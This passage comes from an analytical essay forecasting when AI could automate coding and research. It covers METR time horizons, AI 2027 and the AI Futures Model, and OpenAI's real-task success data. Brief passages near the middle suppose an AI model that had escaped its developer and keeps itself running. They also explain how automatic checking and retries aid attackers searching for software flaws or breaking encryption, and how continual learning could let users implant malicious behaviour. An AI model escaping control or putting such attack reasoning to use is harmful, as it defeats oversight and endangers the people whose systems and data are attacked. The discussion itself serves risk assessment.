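The 3.6 months reported in November is about 110 days, which is slower than the 89 days METR found in January for models since 2024. The tasks changed again in between, so the difference does not show a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons* did predict a slowdown for 2026 or 2027. It argues that companies have recently increased their spending on reinforcement learning very fast, which was easy while it used a small share of their computing power, but that once it uses a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the total.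 That is a plausible reason to expect progress to slow, though the November results gave no clear sign that it had.

The choice of doubling time matters less when the gap is narrow. Going from a working week to a work-month requires two doublings, which take six months on the fastest of METR's trends and 13 on the slowest. The 5.8 doublings needed for 80% success take 17 months on the fastest trend and 37 on the slowest. The recent trend is probably the better guide for a forecast of a year or so, but it becomes steadily less reliable over longer periods.

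### Benchmarks and gaps

AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project released in April 2025, describes how AI might take over its own development within a few years. Its *Timelines Forecast* estimates when the leading company will have a superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One of the forecast's two methods extends METR's trend. The other, called benchmarks and gaps, is meant to address the main weakness of extending a trend, which is that a system may succeed on a benchmark without being able to do the job.

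The forecasters start with RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks of the kind that AI companies do. They then proceed as follows:

1. Fit a curve to models' scores and forecast when the best model will reach the top of the benchmark.
2. List what that model would still lack as a superhuman coder.
3. Estimate how long each of these gaps will take to close.
4. Add those times to the date from the first step.

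One gap is between tasks that a computer can score and the messy, open-ended engineering of a real research project. Speed and cost can be another, since a model that matches the best engineer but is slow and very expensive doesn't meet the definition.

Adding the median times for each gap can underestimate the total. Suppose there are four independent gaps, and each has a 60% chance of taking four months and a 40% chance of taking 24. The median for each is four months, so adding the medians gives 16. But all four gaps close quickly only 13% of the time. The median total is 56 months, because there is a 52% chance that at least two of the gaps are slow. Most estimates for AI have a similar long tail of slow outcomes. Careful forecasters therefore give each gap a probability distribution and have a computer draw thousands of combinations to estimate the total.

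#### titotal's critique and the reply

The best-known criticism of this forecast is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a blogger who writes as titotal. Among other things, titotal argues that the date the forecasters gave for saturating RE-Bench was inconsistent with the trajectory of time horizons in the rest of their work. If the two inputs describe the same models, at least one of them must be wrong.

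The forecasters liked this analysis and accepted that RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in their model. They also dropped one argument for faster-than-exponential growth and admitted that a graph they had shared on social media poorly represented how their model typically reached March 2027. Their fitted curve needs a highest possible score on RE-Bench, which they had guessed, and they argued that guessing was better than fitting no curve. A later update to the forecast moderately lengthened one forecaster's timeline, but he still gave superhuman coders by 2027 a substantial probability.

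The dates moved less than one might expect from a change of this size to the model, partly because the forecasters had chosen a date before they built the detailed model. They later recalled that they first chose 2027 from one member's median estimate, which drew on general arguments about training agents and a crude early version of the gaps method. The model was partly a check on a judgement they had already made. This is a reasonable way to use a model, but it means that the model supports the forecast less than it seems to, and that a flaw in the model does less to refute it.

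#### Gaps that nobody listed

The method's weakest assumption is that the list of gaps is complete. The forum post *Comments on AI 2027* argues that the approach has a bad record because people have poor intuitions about which abilities a task requires, and they discover more gaps once models have closed the original ones. Chess is the standard example. People once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well, but they later built one that could only play chess. A reply printed with the comment acknowledges this danger but says that, for most earlier benchmarks, it was clearer in advance that a machine could solve them and still be far from general intelligence.

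Adding up the time needed to close each gap can also make a forecast too long, because companies work on several weaknesses at once. Four gaps that take 12, 6, 3 and 3 months to close would take 24 months one after another, but only 12 months if work on all of them started together. One improvement may fix more than one weakness. When OpenAI changed how its models kept track of earlier moves in the games of ARC-AGI-3, most of an apparent weakness in reasoning went away.

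### The AI Futures Model

By August 2026, the same group had a different model, in which much of the forecast depends on computing power. Its milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is narrower than the superhuman AI researcher, which must also be good at choosing what to investigate.

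The model tracks effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm reaches the same capability with half the computing power, effective compute doubles even if the company buys no new chips. Lifland and colleagues use three methods, which they call anchors, to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would require.

#### Coding speed-up

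Their preferred anchor is the coding speed-up, or how much faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. A speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters subtract 1 and assume that the remaining gain grows exponentially. In the simplest version,

time needed = doubling time of the gain × log<sub>2</sub>((required speed-up − 1) / (present speed-up − 1))

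Kokotajlo's median inputs are a present speed-up of 2, a required speed-up of 20, and a doubling time of five months for the gain, which is the speed-up minus 1. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2028, counting from August 2026.

Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter:

| Inputs | Time to the Automated Coder |
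|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 months |
| Required speed-up of 32 instead of 20 | 25 months |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months instead of 5 | 15 months |
| Present speed-up of 4 instead of 2 | 13 months |
| Present speed-up of 1.2 instead of 2 | 33 months |

The required speed-up affects the forecast date least, even though it seems the most speculative input. This is an advantage over forecasting from time horizons, where plausible requirements range from a month to infinity. But nobody has a good measurement of the present speed-up. A METR experiment found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, but METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part and risk having to work without it. Anthropic's employees gave an average estimate of 4 times in an April 2026 survey. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated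 1.7 times for AI research work as a whole, which suggests a higher figure for coding alone.

The doubling time comes from the same kind of evidence. In Anthropic's surveys, the speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain (the speed-up minus 1) grew twelvefold and doubled about every two months. Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for this gives about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo uses five months, partly out of deference to other researchers whose impression is that progress is slower. Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but this doesn't affect the doubling time unless the factor by which they exaggerate the gain is growing.

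The full model drops the assumption of a constant doubling time. It treats the share of coding tasks that AI can do as an S-shaped curve, with a long tail of tasks that remain difficult after AI has taken over most others. It also includes changes in the supply of computing power and AI's effect on its own development. The result looks roughly exponential until the Automated Coder is close, then speeds up.

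#### Revenue and the time horizon

The revenue anchor uses the leading AI company's revenue as a sign of how useful its models are. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and in August the forecasters put the index's growth at 15 points a year. They have to guess how much a company would earn just as it reached the Automated Coder. If that were 20 times present revenue, the past relationship would imply about 16 more months of growth in the index at that rate. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year, and at sixfold the twentyfold increase would take 20 months.

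Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power a company devotes to customers instead of research. A company could earn much more without getting closer to automating its engineers. The time horizon measures coding ability more directly, and the model keeps it as the remaining anchor despite doubts about how long a horizon is enough. Each forecaster decides how much weight to give each anchor, and the model combines the results.

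#### The August forecasts

The forecasters then adjust the model's output for things it leaves out. These were their final estimates in August 2026 for the arrival of the Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

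All three assume that development goes as fast as technically possible, so a pause by companies or governments would push the dates back. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* admits that its authors hadn't been clear about this assumption, and that some of them had assumed no slowdown while their documentation implied the opposite.

Lifland made his forecast later than the model's because earlier models had turned out to have mistakes, and because a shortage of good training data might slow progress more than the model assumes. Halstead thought the model was overconfident, so he lowered its chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from almost 90% to 80%.

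Kokotajlo was struck that the three anchors gave him almost the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because he chose the inputs for all three and the anchors feed into one model of how effective compute grows, so an error in that model would move every date in the same direction. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, though Lifland had seen the results of the simple speed-up model. They acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

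The model's weakest assumption is probably that one quantity, effective compute, is enough to describe progress. The group that built it calls a single number for training compute increasingly fraught. The model's forecasts have also moved a lot. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns* reported that an earlier version, in December 2025, put autonomous coding in the 2030s. In November 2026 the group brought its dates forward again, and it now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, according to thezvi.

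### Surveys and prediction platforms

Forecasters can use a survey to estimate a date without a model of AI progress. The organisers define a milestone and ask many people which year they expect it to arrive, or how likely it is to arrive by a given year. They usually report the median because a single extreme answer, such as "never", hardly changes it.

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The Automated Coder is a different milestone from either, and could arrive decades before robots can do every manual job. Comparing 2047 with Kokotajlo's 2027 therefore exaggerates how much the forecasters disagree, although they would still disagree a good deal if they all answered the same question.

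A median also leaves out people's reasons. One researcher may answer 2047 because continual learning seems very hard, and another because laboratories and factories take a long time to build. If somebody solved continual learning tomorrow, the first should move their date much earlier and the second should hardly change it, but you couldn't tell from the published median which kind of researcher was more common.

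Prediction platforms improve on this by letting people revise their forecasts and by scoring them. A common rule penalises a forecaster by (*p* − *o*)<sup>2</sup>, where *p* is the probability they gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.21 if they say so and 0.25 if they claim 90%, so exaggerating worsens their expected score. This works well for elections, but for a milestone that may be 20 years away, forecasters get no feedback until it is too late to learn from it, and some may copy the current median.

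Short-term questions help in part, because organisers can score the forecasts within a year. AI Digest ran a survey on what would happen during 2025. About half of its questions concerned benchmarks related to AI research, and the rest concerned real-world effects. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that the questions help track whether events are moving towards a world like that of AI 2027. But someone who predicts next year's benchmark scores well may have no special insight into what those scores mean for full automation.

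The weakest assumption behind any survey or forecasting platform is that people's errors cancel out. They do if people have separate information and make independent mistakes. But many forecasters now look at the same METR chart and read the same few analyses, so a mistake in those sources can shift the whole crowd, and a thousand forecasts may contain much less evidence than a thousand independent ones would.

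### The last gap

Whichever approach a forecaster takes, a milestone such as the full automation of research arrives only when the last necessary gap has closed. Suppose there are five gaps, and each has a 50% chance of closing by the end of 2028. If they are independent, the chance that all five close by then is

0.5<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.03

or about 3%. If they are fully correlated, so that they all close or all stay open, the chance is 50%. Two forecasters could agree about every single gap and still differ by a factor of 16 on the milestone.

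The true figure is probably somewhere in between, since the gaps share some causes. More computing power helps with nearly all of them, though continual learning may also need a new idea. For example, progress might be equally likely to be fast or slow, with each gap having an 80% chance of closing by the date in the fast case and a 20% chance in the slow case. Each gap's overall chance is then still 50%, and the chance that all five close is about 16%.

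The effect on dates can be just as large. Suppose that each of the five gaps has an even chance of closing within two years, and that its monthly chance of closing stays constant while it is open. If the gaps close independently, it takes almost six years to reach an even chance that all five have closed.

Trend extrapolation comes close to assuming that all the abilities a milestone needs are fully correlated. It uses a single number to represent them all, so any ability the number doesn't measure must either improve in step with it or not matter. Forecasting automated research from METR's time horizon, for example, assumes that judgement, reliability and learning on the job will be good enough by the time the horizon is long enough. The November results make that doubtful for judgement, which lagged well behind software skills.

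*Benchmarks and gaps* treats the gaps separately but places them in a sequence. Correlation between the times needed to close them then affects the spread of possible dates more than the average. If whatever delays closing one gap also delays closing the others, very early and very late dates both become more likely. The AI Futures Model puts all coding tasks on one scale of capability, so no task can stay out of reach while effective compute keeps growing. Its long tail of difficult tasks allows for a last gap that takes much longer to close, but the forecasters have to guess how long the tail is. In a survey, each respondent makes their own assumption about how the gaps are related, often without realising it. Asking about each gap as well as the milestone would reveal these assumptions.

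This arithmetic applies only to milestones that require every gap to be closed. A company that keeps a few people to choose research directions can automate most of its other work before models have good judgement, and a criminal who can buy a stolen password doesn't have to wait for a model that can break into the network by itself. Forecasts of full automation may therefore be a poor guide to when the first serious harm will come, which could be years earlier.

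## Do test results overstate what models can do in real work?

Forecasts that extend METR's trend are based on tasks that researchers wrote as tests. In 2026 OpenAI and Google published figures on how often AI agents succeed at the work their own employees give them, and these success rates are much lower than test results would suggest. If agents' performance on real work lags behind their test performance but improves at the same rate, the forecast dates move back by a year or two. If it also improves more slowly, the delay could be more than ten years.

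### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI first described its method in September. An AI agent judges whether a coding agent succeeded at what a researcher asked for. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome the judging agent can't establish, and groups the rest by how long a person would probably have needed. Leaving those tasks out may make the coding agents' success rate look too high, since the outcome is probably hardest to establish for the open-ended work that they do worst.

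The November report used an updated method and counted only tasks that agents completed without human intervention, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Estimated human time | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents often complete tasks with some human help. In the September data, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Counting these tasks as successes would give a success rate more than twice as high as counting only those completed without help.

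Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. The highest and lowest figures in the next table come from OpenAI, and others come from iXBT and TechRadar. Some rows cover broad categories and others cover single activities, so the rows may overlap.

| Kind of work | Success without intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
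| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

With a spread this wide, the average can change even if the agents don't. If researchers split their requests equally between monitoring and serving code, the average success rate is 52%. If they shift to three monitoring tasks for every serving task, it rises to about 66% with the same model. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise from March to October can't be attributed to capability alone. Such a change could also hide some of the improvement if the tasks within each time band became harder. In September, the company reported that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer work than before.

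### Naam's argument

The technologist and writer Ramez Naam thinks these data discredit the best-known charts of AI progress. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he compares two estimates of the 80% time horizon, one from tests and one from the companies' records of real use. Among the models METR has measured, five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) correspond to about one doubling of the 80% horizon, so a model's ECI score gives a rough test-based estimate even if METR hasn't tested it.

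Naam finds that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart when it announced Gemini 4 Argon. The ECI-based estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long. The original AI 2027 scenario is off by a factor of more than 100. Naam also says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either the scenario or an extension of METR's chart would predict.

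Naam's 16-minute horizon is already higher than OpenAI's own figures imply, because he corrects for the fact that researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and that agents' tools sometimes break. If one task in ten were impossible, an agent that completed 72% of all tasks would have completed 80% of the possible ones. He acknowledges that the size of the correction is uncertain but says it makes little difference to his conclusions.

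Some of the factor of 33 comes from measuring hours differently. METR times people who have the right skills but have never seen the code. Naam notes that someone who knows the code might be up to ten times faster, and that METR and the AI 2027 forecasters both expected real work to look harder for this reason. If OpenAI's time estimates refer to its own experienced staff, a tenfold difference in speed would leave only a factor of about 3 to explain. The full factor would still matter to a company that wanted to replace those staff, but it would not mean that METR had measured its tasks wrongly.

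The nine-hour figure is also an estimate. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview in May was 3.1 hours, about 12 times Naam's figure for OpenAI. The rest of the 33-fold difference comes from using the ECI to estimate how much newer models have improved.

### What a factor of 33 does to a date

If the horizon measured in tests is 33 times too long, it is about five doublings ahead of the horizon in real work, since 33 is about 2<sup>5</sup>. At four months per doubling, models would need about 20 months to do in real work what they can do in tests now. The forecast would still give a date, but it would be about 21 months later with Google's factor of 41 and about 27 months later with a factor of 100.

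A slower growth rate matters much more, because it makes every remaining doubling take longer. The table applies the previous section's formula to a milestone of one work-month (167 hours) at 80% success, counting from October 2026.

| Present 80% horizon | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.8 hours (tests) | 4 months | 4.2 | March 2028 |
| 16 minutes (real work) | 4 months | 9.3 | November 2029 |
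| 16 minutes | 5 months | 9.3 | August 2030 |
| 16 minutes | 19 months | 9.3 | Mid-2041 |

Naam himself observes that exponential growth soon makes up for even a hundredfold discrepancy. His case against short timelines therefore depends more on the growth rate than on the factor of 33.

### Is real work improving more slowly?

OpenAI's agents are getting better at longer tasks. In October they completed 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks, a higher rate than they achieved in March on tasks half as long. At that modest success rate, the length of task they could complete more than doubled in seven months.

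METR's S-shaped curve gives a rough estimate for other levels of success. It has two unknowns, the horizon and the slope, so the success rates for two time bands are enough to fit it. Taking the geometric midpoint of each band (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours) gives these horizons:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
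| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50% success, models' time horizons on real work grew only a little more slowly than on METR's tests, where they double about every four months. At 80% success, they grew far more slowly, as Naam says. The October figure of 16 minutes also matches his, but partly by chance, because this simple fit leaves out his correction for bad tasks.

The 80% result is fragile because it lies far outside the success rates used in the fit. If agents had completed 31% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper, the 80% horizon would be 32 minutes and the doubling time would be about five months. So a slightly worse result on long tasks would make progress at high reliability look more than three times as fast. If a tenth of October's tasks were impossible, the October horizon would rise to 26 minutes. Naam had figures for more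 time bands, so his estimate should be less fragile, but he still measured a change over only a few months at one company. Google has published figures for only one period, so we can't tell whether the gap is growing there.

There is therefore good evidence that test results greatly overstate what models can do in real work, but only weak evidence that models improve more slowly at real work than on tests, except where high reliability is required. An older result suggests that the gap stays roughly constant. METR scored the tasks in its 2025 paper for messiness and found that mess hurt models more than people, but that models were improving about as fast on messy tasks as on neat ones, according to the blog post *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*. Those models are now old, and even METR's messier tasks were tidy compared with real work.

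#### The responses

Hanania, a political commentator who regards AI as a normal technology, used Naam's chart in a dispute with a critic called Mouthy Infidel. The critic had argued that METR's horizons, the ECI and RE-Bench all show exponential growth, and that extending these trends suggests very short timelines. Naam's data are a fair answer, since three benchmarks can show the same trend and all fail to measure the same thing.

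A stronger objection comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, which thezvi read as evidence that progress is speeding up. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. thezvi adds that the acceleration is visible only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models.

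This doesn't refute Naam directly, because METR measured the acceleration with a capability index, and he doubts that such indexes reflect real work. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. But if METR is right about the cause, agents with a short 80% horizon are already useful enough to speed up a large company's research. Naam can't check this against Anthropic's task data, because the company hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's and required METR to redact some of its evidence. He calls that irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

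OpenAI's staff also value agents more than a 16-minute horizon would suggest. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). A researcher can start several agents, throw away the failures and correct the near misses. Although the 80% horizon is a good measure of what people can hand over without checking, it is a poor measure of how much agents help them.

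### Why jobs are harder than tests

#### Tasks that a computer can grade

Benchmark designers need to score thousands of attempts, so they choose tasks with a definite right answer. Witkin quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones. Automatic scoring leaves less room for open-ended solutions and value judgements. The tasks involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize a single mistake. Lee points out that in a workplace, the goal may change halfway through a project, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good.

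METR added judgement-heavy tasks in November, and models did much worse on them. But difficulty in grading can't fully explain the weak results, because agents at OpenAI did worst on serving code, and a computer can check fairly easily whether that code runs and how fast. Serving code has to fit into a large system that the company has built up over years, so a lack of context may hurt agents more than a lack of clear feedback.

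#### Missing context

Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* discusses why models with a time horizon of about an hour had not automated most one-hour tasks. For example, most emails take less than an hour to write, and people still write them. Part of the reason is that models lack context. The writer of an email knows what the recipient agreed to last month and which subject to avoid, and explaining this to a model may take longer than writing the email.

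METR's tasks don't show how much models struggle when they lack context, because the tasks include everything needed to solve them. The people METR timed were as new to the code as the models were, so neither had the advantage of already knowing it. At OpenAI, however, an agent has to do the work of an employee who remembers why an earlier experiment failed.

#### Unclear instructions

People who write a benchmark spend a lot of time making each request precise, but a busy researcher may type one sentence and assume the rest is obvious. An experienced colleague would often guess what was meant or ask, while an agent may work for hours on the wrong problem.

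Whether to count this as the agent's failure depends on what the forecast is about. Naam's correction for ambiguous tasks makes sense for estimating how capable the model is. For a forecast of when companies will replace their researchers, the uncorrected figure may be better, because understanding vague requests is part of a researcher's job.

#### Code that works but nobody wants

Maintainers, who decide which changes a software project accepts, may reject code that passes every test. The code may duplicate existing code, fix a symptom but not its cause, or be so hard to read that the next change will break it. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers complained of "AI slop" that needs close review before they use it at a larger scale.

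These rejections affect the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. If maintainers rejected a quarter of the code that passes its tests, regardless of task length, a model that always passed the tests would have a real success rate of 75%. It could have a very long 50% horizon but would have no 80% horizon. Rejections are probably rarer for short tasks, so in practice the model would have a short 80% horizon. This may be why OpenAI's agents improved so much at 50% success and so little at 80%.

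The need for reliability can explain much of the discount even without these other problems. *Where's my ten minute AGI*, the forum version of Epoch AI's essay, estimates that requiring high reliability alone can shrink a one-hour time horizon more than tenfold.

### Dangers with the smallest discount

Harmful projects also involve missing context and results that are hard to judge. Laboratory work on a virus gives slow feedback, and a model that had escaped its developer would have to keep itself running among strangers, in conditions unlike those of a test. Test results probably overstate what models can do in both cases nearly as much as they do in other real work.

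Test results overstate real-world ability much less when an attacker can check the result automatically. The reviewer of METR's paper calls such a check a test oracle, and considers whether one exists the most important question about a month-long task. The reviewer expects models to succeed at such tasks half the time within five years if they have a test oracle. Marcus argued in May that the methods behind Claude Mythos probably work best in fields such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can verify the answer. He offered this as a reason to doubt that superintelligence was near, but a computer can also verify the results of a search for software flaws, and an attacker has no reason to care whether the code is readable.

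An attacker who can automatically check whether an attempt worked doesn't need an 80% success rate, because the model can keep trying. In March's fitted curve for OpenAI's agents, tasks with a 5% success rate are 76 times as long as those with an 80% success rate. A few dozen retries could more than cancel a factor of 33 if failures do the attacker little harm and the curve holds at such low success rates. OpenAI's two time bands aren't enough to show whether it does. Retries help less inside a guarded network, where a model can't easily check whether a defender has noticed it.

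Breaking encryption is an even clearer case. The widely used RSA system relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is a very large number, but anyone with a candidate pair can check it with a single multiplication. In December 2026, thezvi described in *AI #197* a joint statement by three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency, on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, joined the government in urging a rapid move to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. thezvi was still waiting for details, so the episode is not yet good evidence of what AI can do. But an AI system that found a faster way to break a code could confirm it within seconds, without a colleague's judgement or any knowledge of the organisation whose messages it was reading.

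## Are some gaps beyond the reach of present methods?

The forecasts so far are based on the assumption that each gap will close if models keep improving as they have. Some researchers think a few gaps are differences in kind, which more data, computing power and training of the present sort would never close. Printed maps became more detailed for centuries, but added detail could never show readers where they were standing. Even a very steady trend in map detail would not have helped anyone predict when satellite navigation would arrive.

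A test score that stays flat while others rise is one sign of a difference in kind. In the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage. A flat score is only a warning, though, because a single new method can raise it. Sceptics of short timelines also point to poor generalisation and the difficulty of making models very reliable.

### Continual learning

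Developers normally freeze a model's weights at release, so the model loses what it learns in a session when the session ends. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, call this a kind of amnesia.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in July 2025 that the obvious remedy, a longer context window, would not be enough, according to TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025). In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. Going from 2 million tokens to 1 billion makes the text 500 times longer and requires 250,000 times as many comparisons. Some jobs might need much less text. Someone who read for a whole working year at 20,000 tokens an hour would get through 40 million tokens, though that leaves out everything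 the person saw, tried and got wrong. Handling 40 million tokens takes 400 times as many comparisons as handling 2 million.

Another workaround is for the model to write notes for its next session. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, Patel compares this to a line of students who have never played the saxophone, each of whom has one try and then writes advice for the next. He thinks no amount of advice would let the last student play well on a first attempt. The comparison suits skills that people find hard to put into words, but it is less convincing for facts about a customer or a company's filing system, which a model can look up in its notes.

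A more direct approach is to keep training the model on its own work, but new training tends to overwrite older abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and most jobs don't provide a clear signal of which actions to reinforce. Personal versions would also be expensive to run. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 uses its chips fully only when it is generating more than 2,400 pieces of text at once. A large company could keep its own version that busy, but an individual might need over 100 times as much computing power per answer. Small add-on sets of weights would avoid much of this cost, if they can hold enough of what the model learns.

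The clearest progress in 2026 was in learning within a session, as Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games. Its weights did not change, so without a record of the old session, it would have to start again in a new one. In August, Patel still wrote about continual learning as something that had yet to arrive.

If continual learning does arrive, it will make safety tests harder to interpret. Most of them assume that a developer trains a model, checks it and then releases it. The 2025 conference talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* warns that many alignment methods also assume a single unchanging model. Patel worries that users could slip malicious behaviour into a model that learns from them, and he suggests monthly or quarterly inspections. An argument that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous would need new evidence after every important update.

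### How Patel changed his mind

In June 2025, Patel (2025) argued for longer timelines because models lack continual learning. After spending over a hundred hours building language-model tools to help produce his podcast, he concluded that large companies were holding back from using the models because it was "genuinely hard to get normal humanlike labor" out of them, not because managers were too cautious. A summary of the video version, *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, gives 2032 as his date for AI that learns on the job as people do. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed with him that the lack of continual learning was a major bottleneck.

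In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) pointed out that AI companies were paying other firms to build practice environments in which models learned to use a web browser or Excel. He argued that there would be little reason to teach models these skills in advance if they would soon learn them on the job. A summary of the narrated version, *What are we scaling?* (2025), reports that he expected human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years after the first working version. He cited the precedent of learning within a context window, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and researchers were still improving. He didn't expect full automation of knowledge work by 2030.

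Eleven months later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected superintelligence by 2030 and thought 2027 was plausible. The reasons included METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, and OpenAI's report that the heaviest tenth of AI users among its researchers had gone from about $1,000 of coding-agent use a day to over $7,000 during the summer.

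Mathematics seems to have affected Patel more. Toby Ord, a philosopher, had written that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. He thinks they matter even less in AI research, where companies want whatever trains a better model and care little for theory. He cites the researcher Sholto Douglas, who believes people could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining existing ideas. Models are now very good at doing that.

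In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, from late November, Patel repeats his 2025 argument that the lack of basic learning abilities makes models less productive, and says GPT-6 can't be his video editor. But he has changed his mind about who will close the gap. He now thinks a model that is good only at AI research could make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and that the models at the end of that year would learn much as people do.

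Kokotajlo similarly told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that he expects present models' need for huge amounts of data to "melt away" once AI research is automated. Lambert (2026) disagrees in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. He expects models to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering behind large training runs, which would make experiments far easier, but he doesn't think that will make the models "dramatically different in nature".

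Much depends on whether researchers can measure continual learning quickly. Testing whether a model has become a better colleague over six months could take six months, and an automated researcher can't try thousands of ideas at that pace. Patel suggests faster substitutes, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. ARC-AGI-3 measures something close to that, but Astra got a near-perfect score on it and still couldn't do a video editor's job. Harder games may be a better guide, but researchers still have to show that progress on them carries over to jobs.

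### Generalisation

Sutskever said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are much worse at applying what they have learned to cases unlike their training examples. He called this "a very fundamental thing" but did not conclude that AI had reached its limit. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) summarises his view that an age of scaling ran from 2020 to 2025 and that another age of research would follow.

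The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives an example of poor generalisation in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review. In one school problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The size doesn't matter, so the answer is 190. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details like this to simple problems, and every model they tested did substantially worse.

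Mitchell gives two reasons why a good score can hide this weakness. A model may have seen the questions before. GPT-4, for example, did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. A system may also rely on an accidental clue. A 2018 study found that a network trained to recognise skin cancer was more likely to call a mark malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because doctors often measure the marks that worry them. Mitchell argues that we can't assume a model that passes a hard exam can do easier work in the same subject, as a person usually can.

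Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, goes further. In a 2022 essay that Mitchell quotes, he and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence", however long the training. Mitchell's explanation is that people learn by acting in the world and have bodies, drives and curiosity, while a language model learns mainly by predicting text. Sutskever argued in 2023 that predicting text well requires a model of the world the text describes. He could be right about both this and generalisation, because a model might build a good picture of the world and still need far more examples than a child.

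LeCun and Browning's sentence no longer describes the leading models very well. Developers also train them on images and sound, and reinforcement learning lets them act and see the results, at least inside a computer. In 2025, the models were still weak at understanding physical events. IntPhys 2, a test from Meta, measures whether models can tell if the events in a video are physically possible, and Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models did only slightly better than chance.

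Models probably generalise worse than people. There is much less evidence that present methods can't improve this, and newer models are much better at some unfamiliar tasks. For example, Astra did far better than Sol on ARC-AGI-3, even with the standard software. However, developers can train models on similar games, which may explain some of that gain.

### The cost of each further nine

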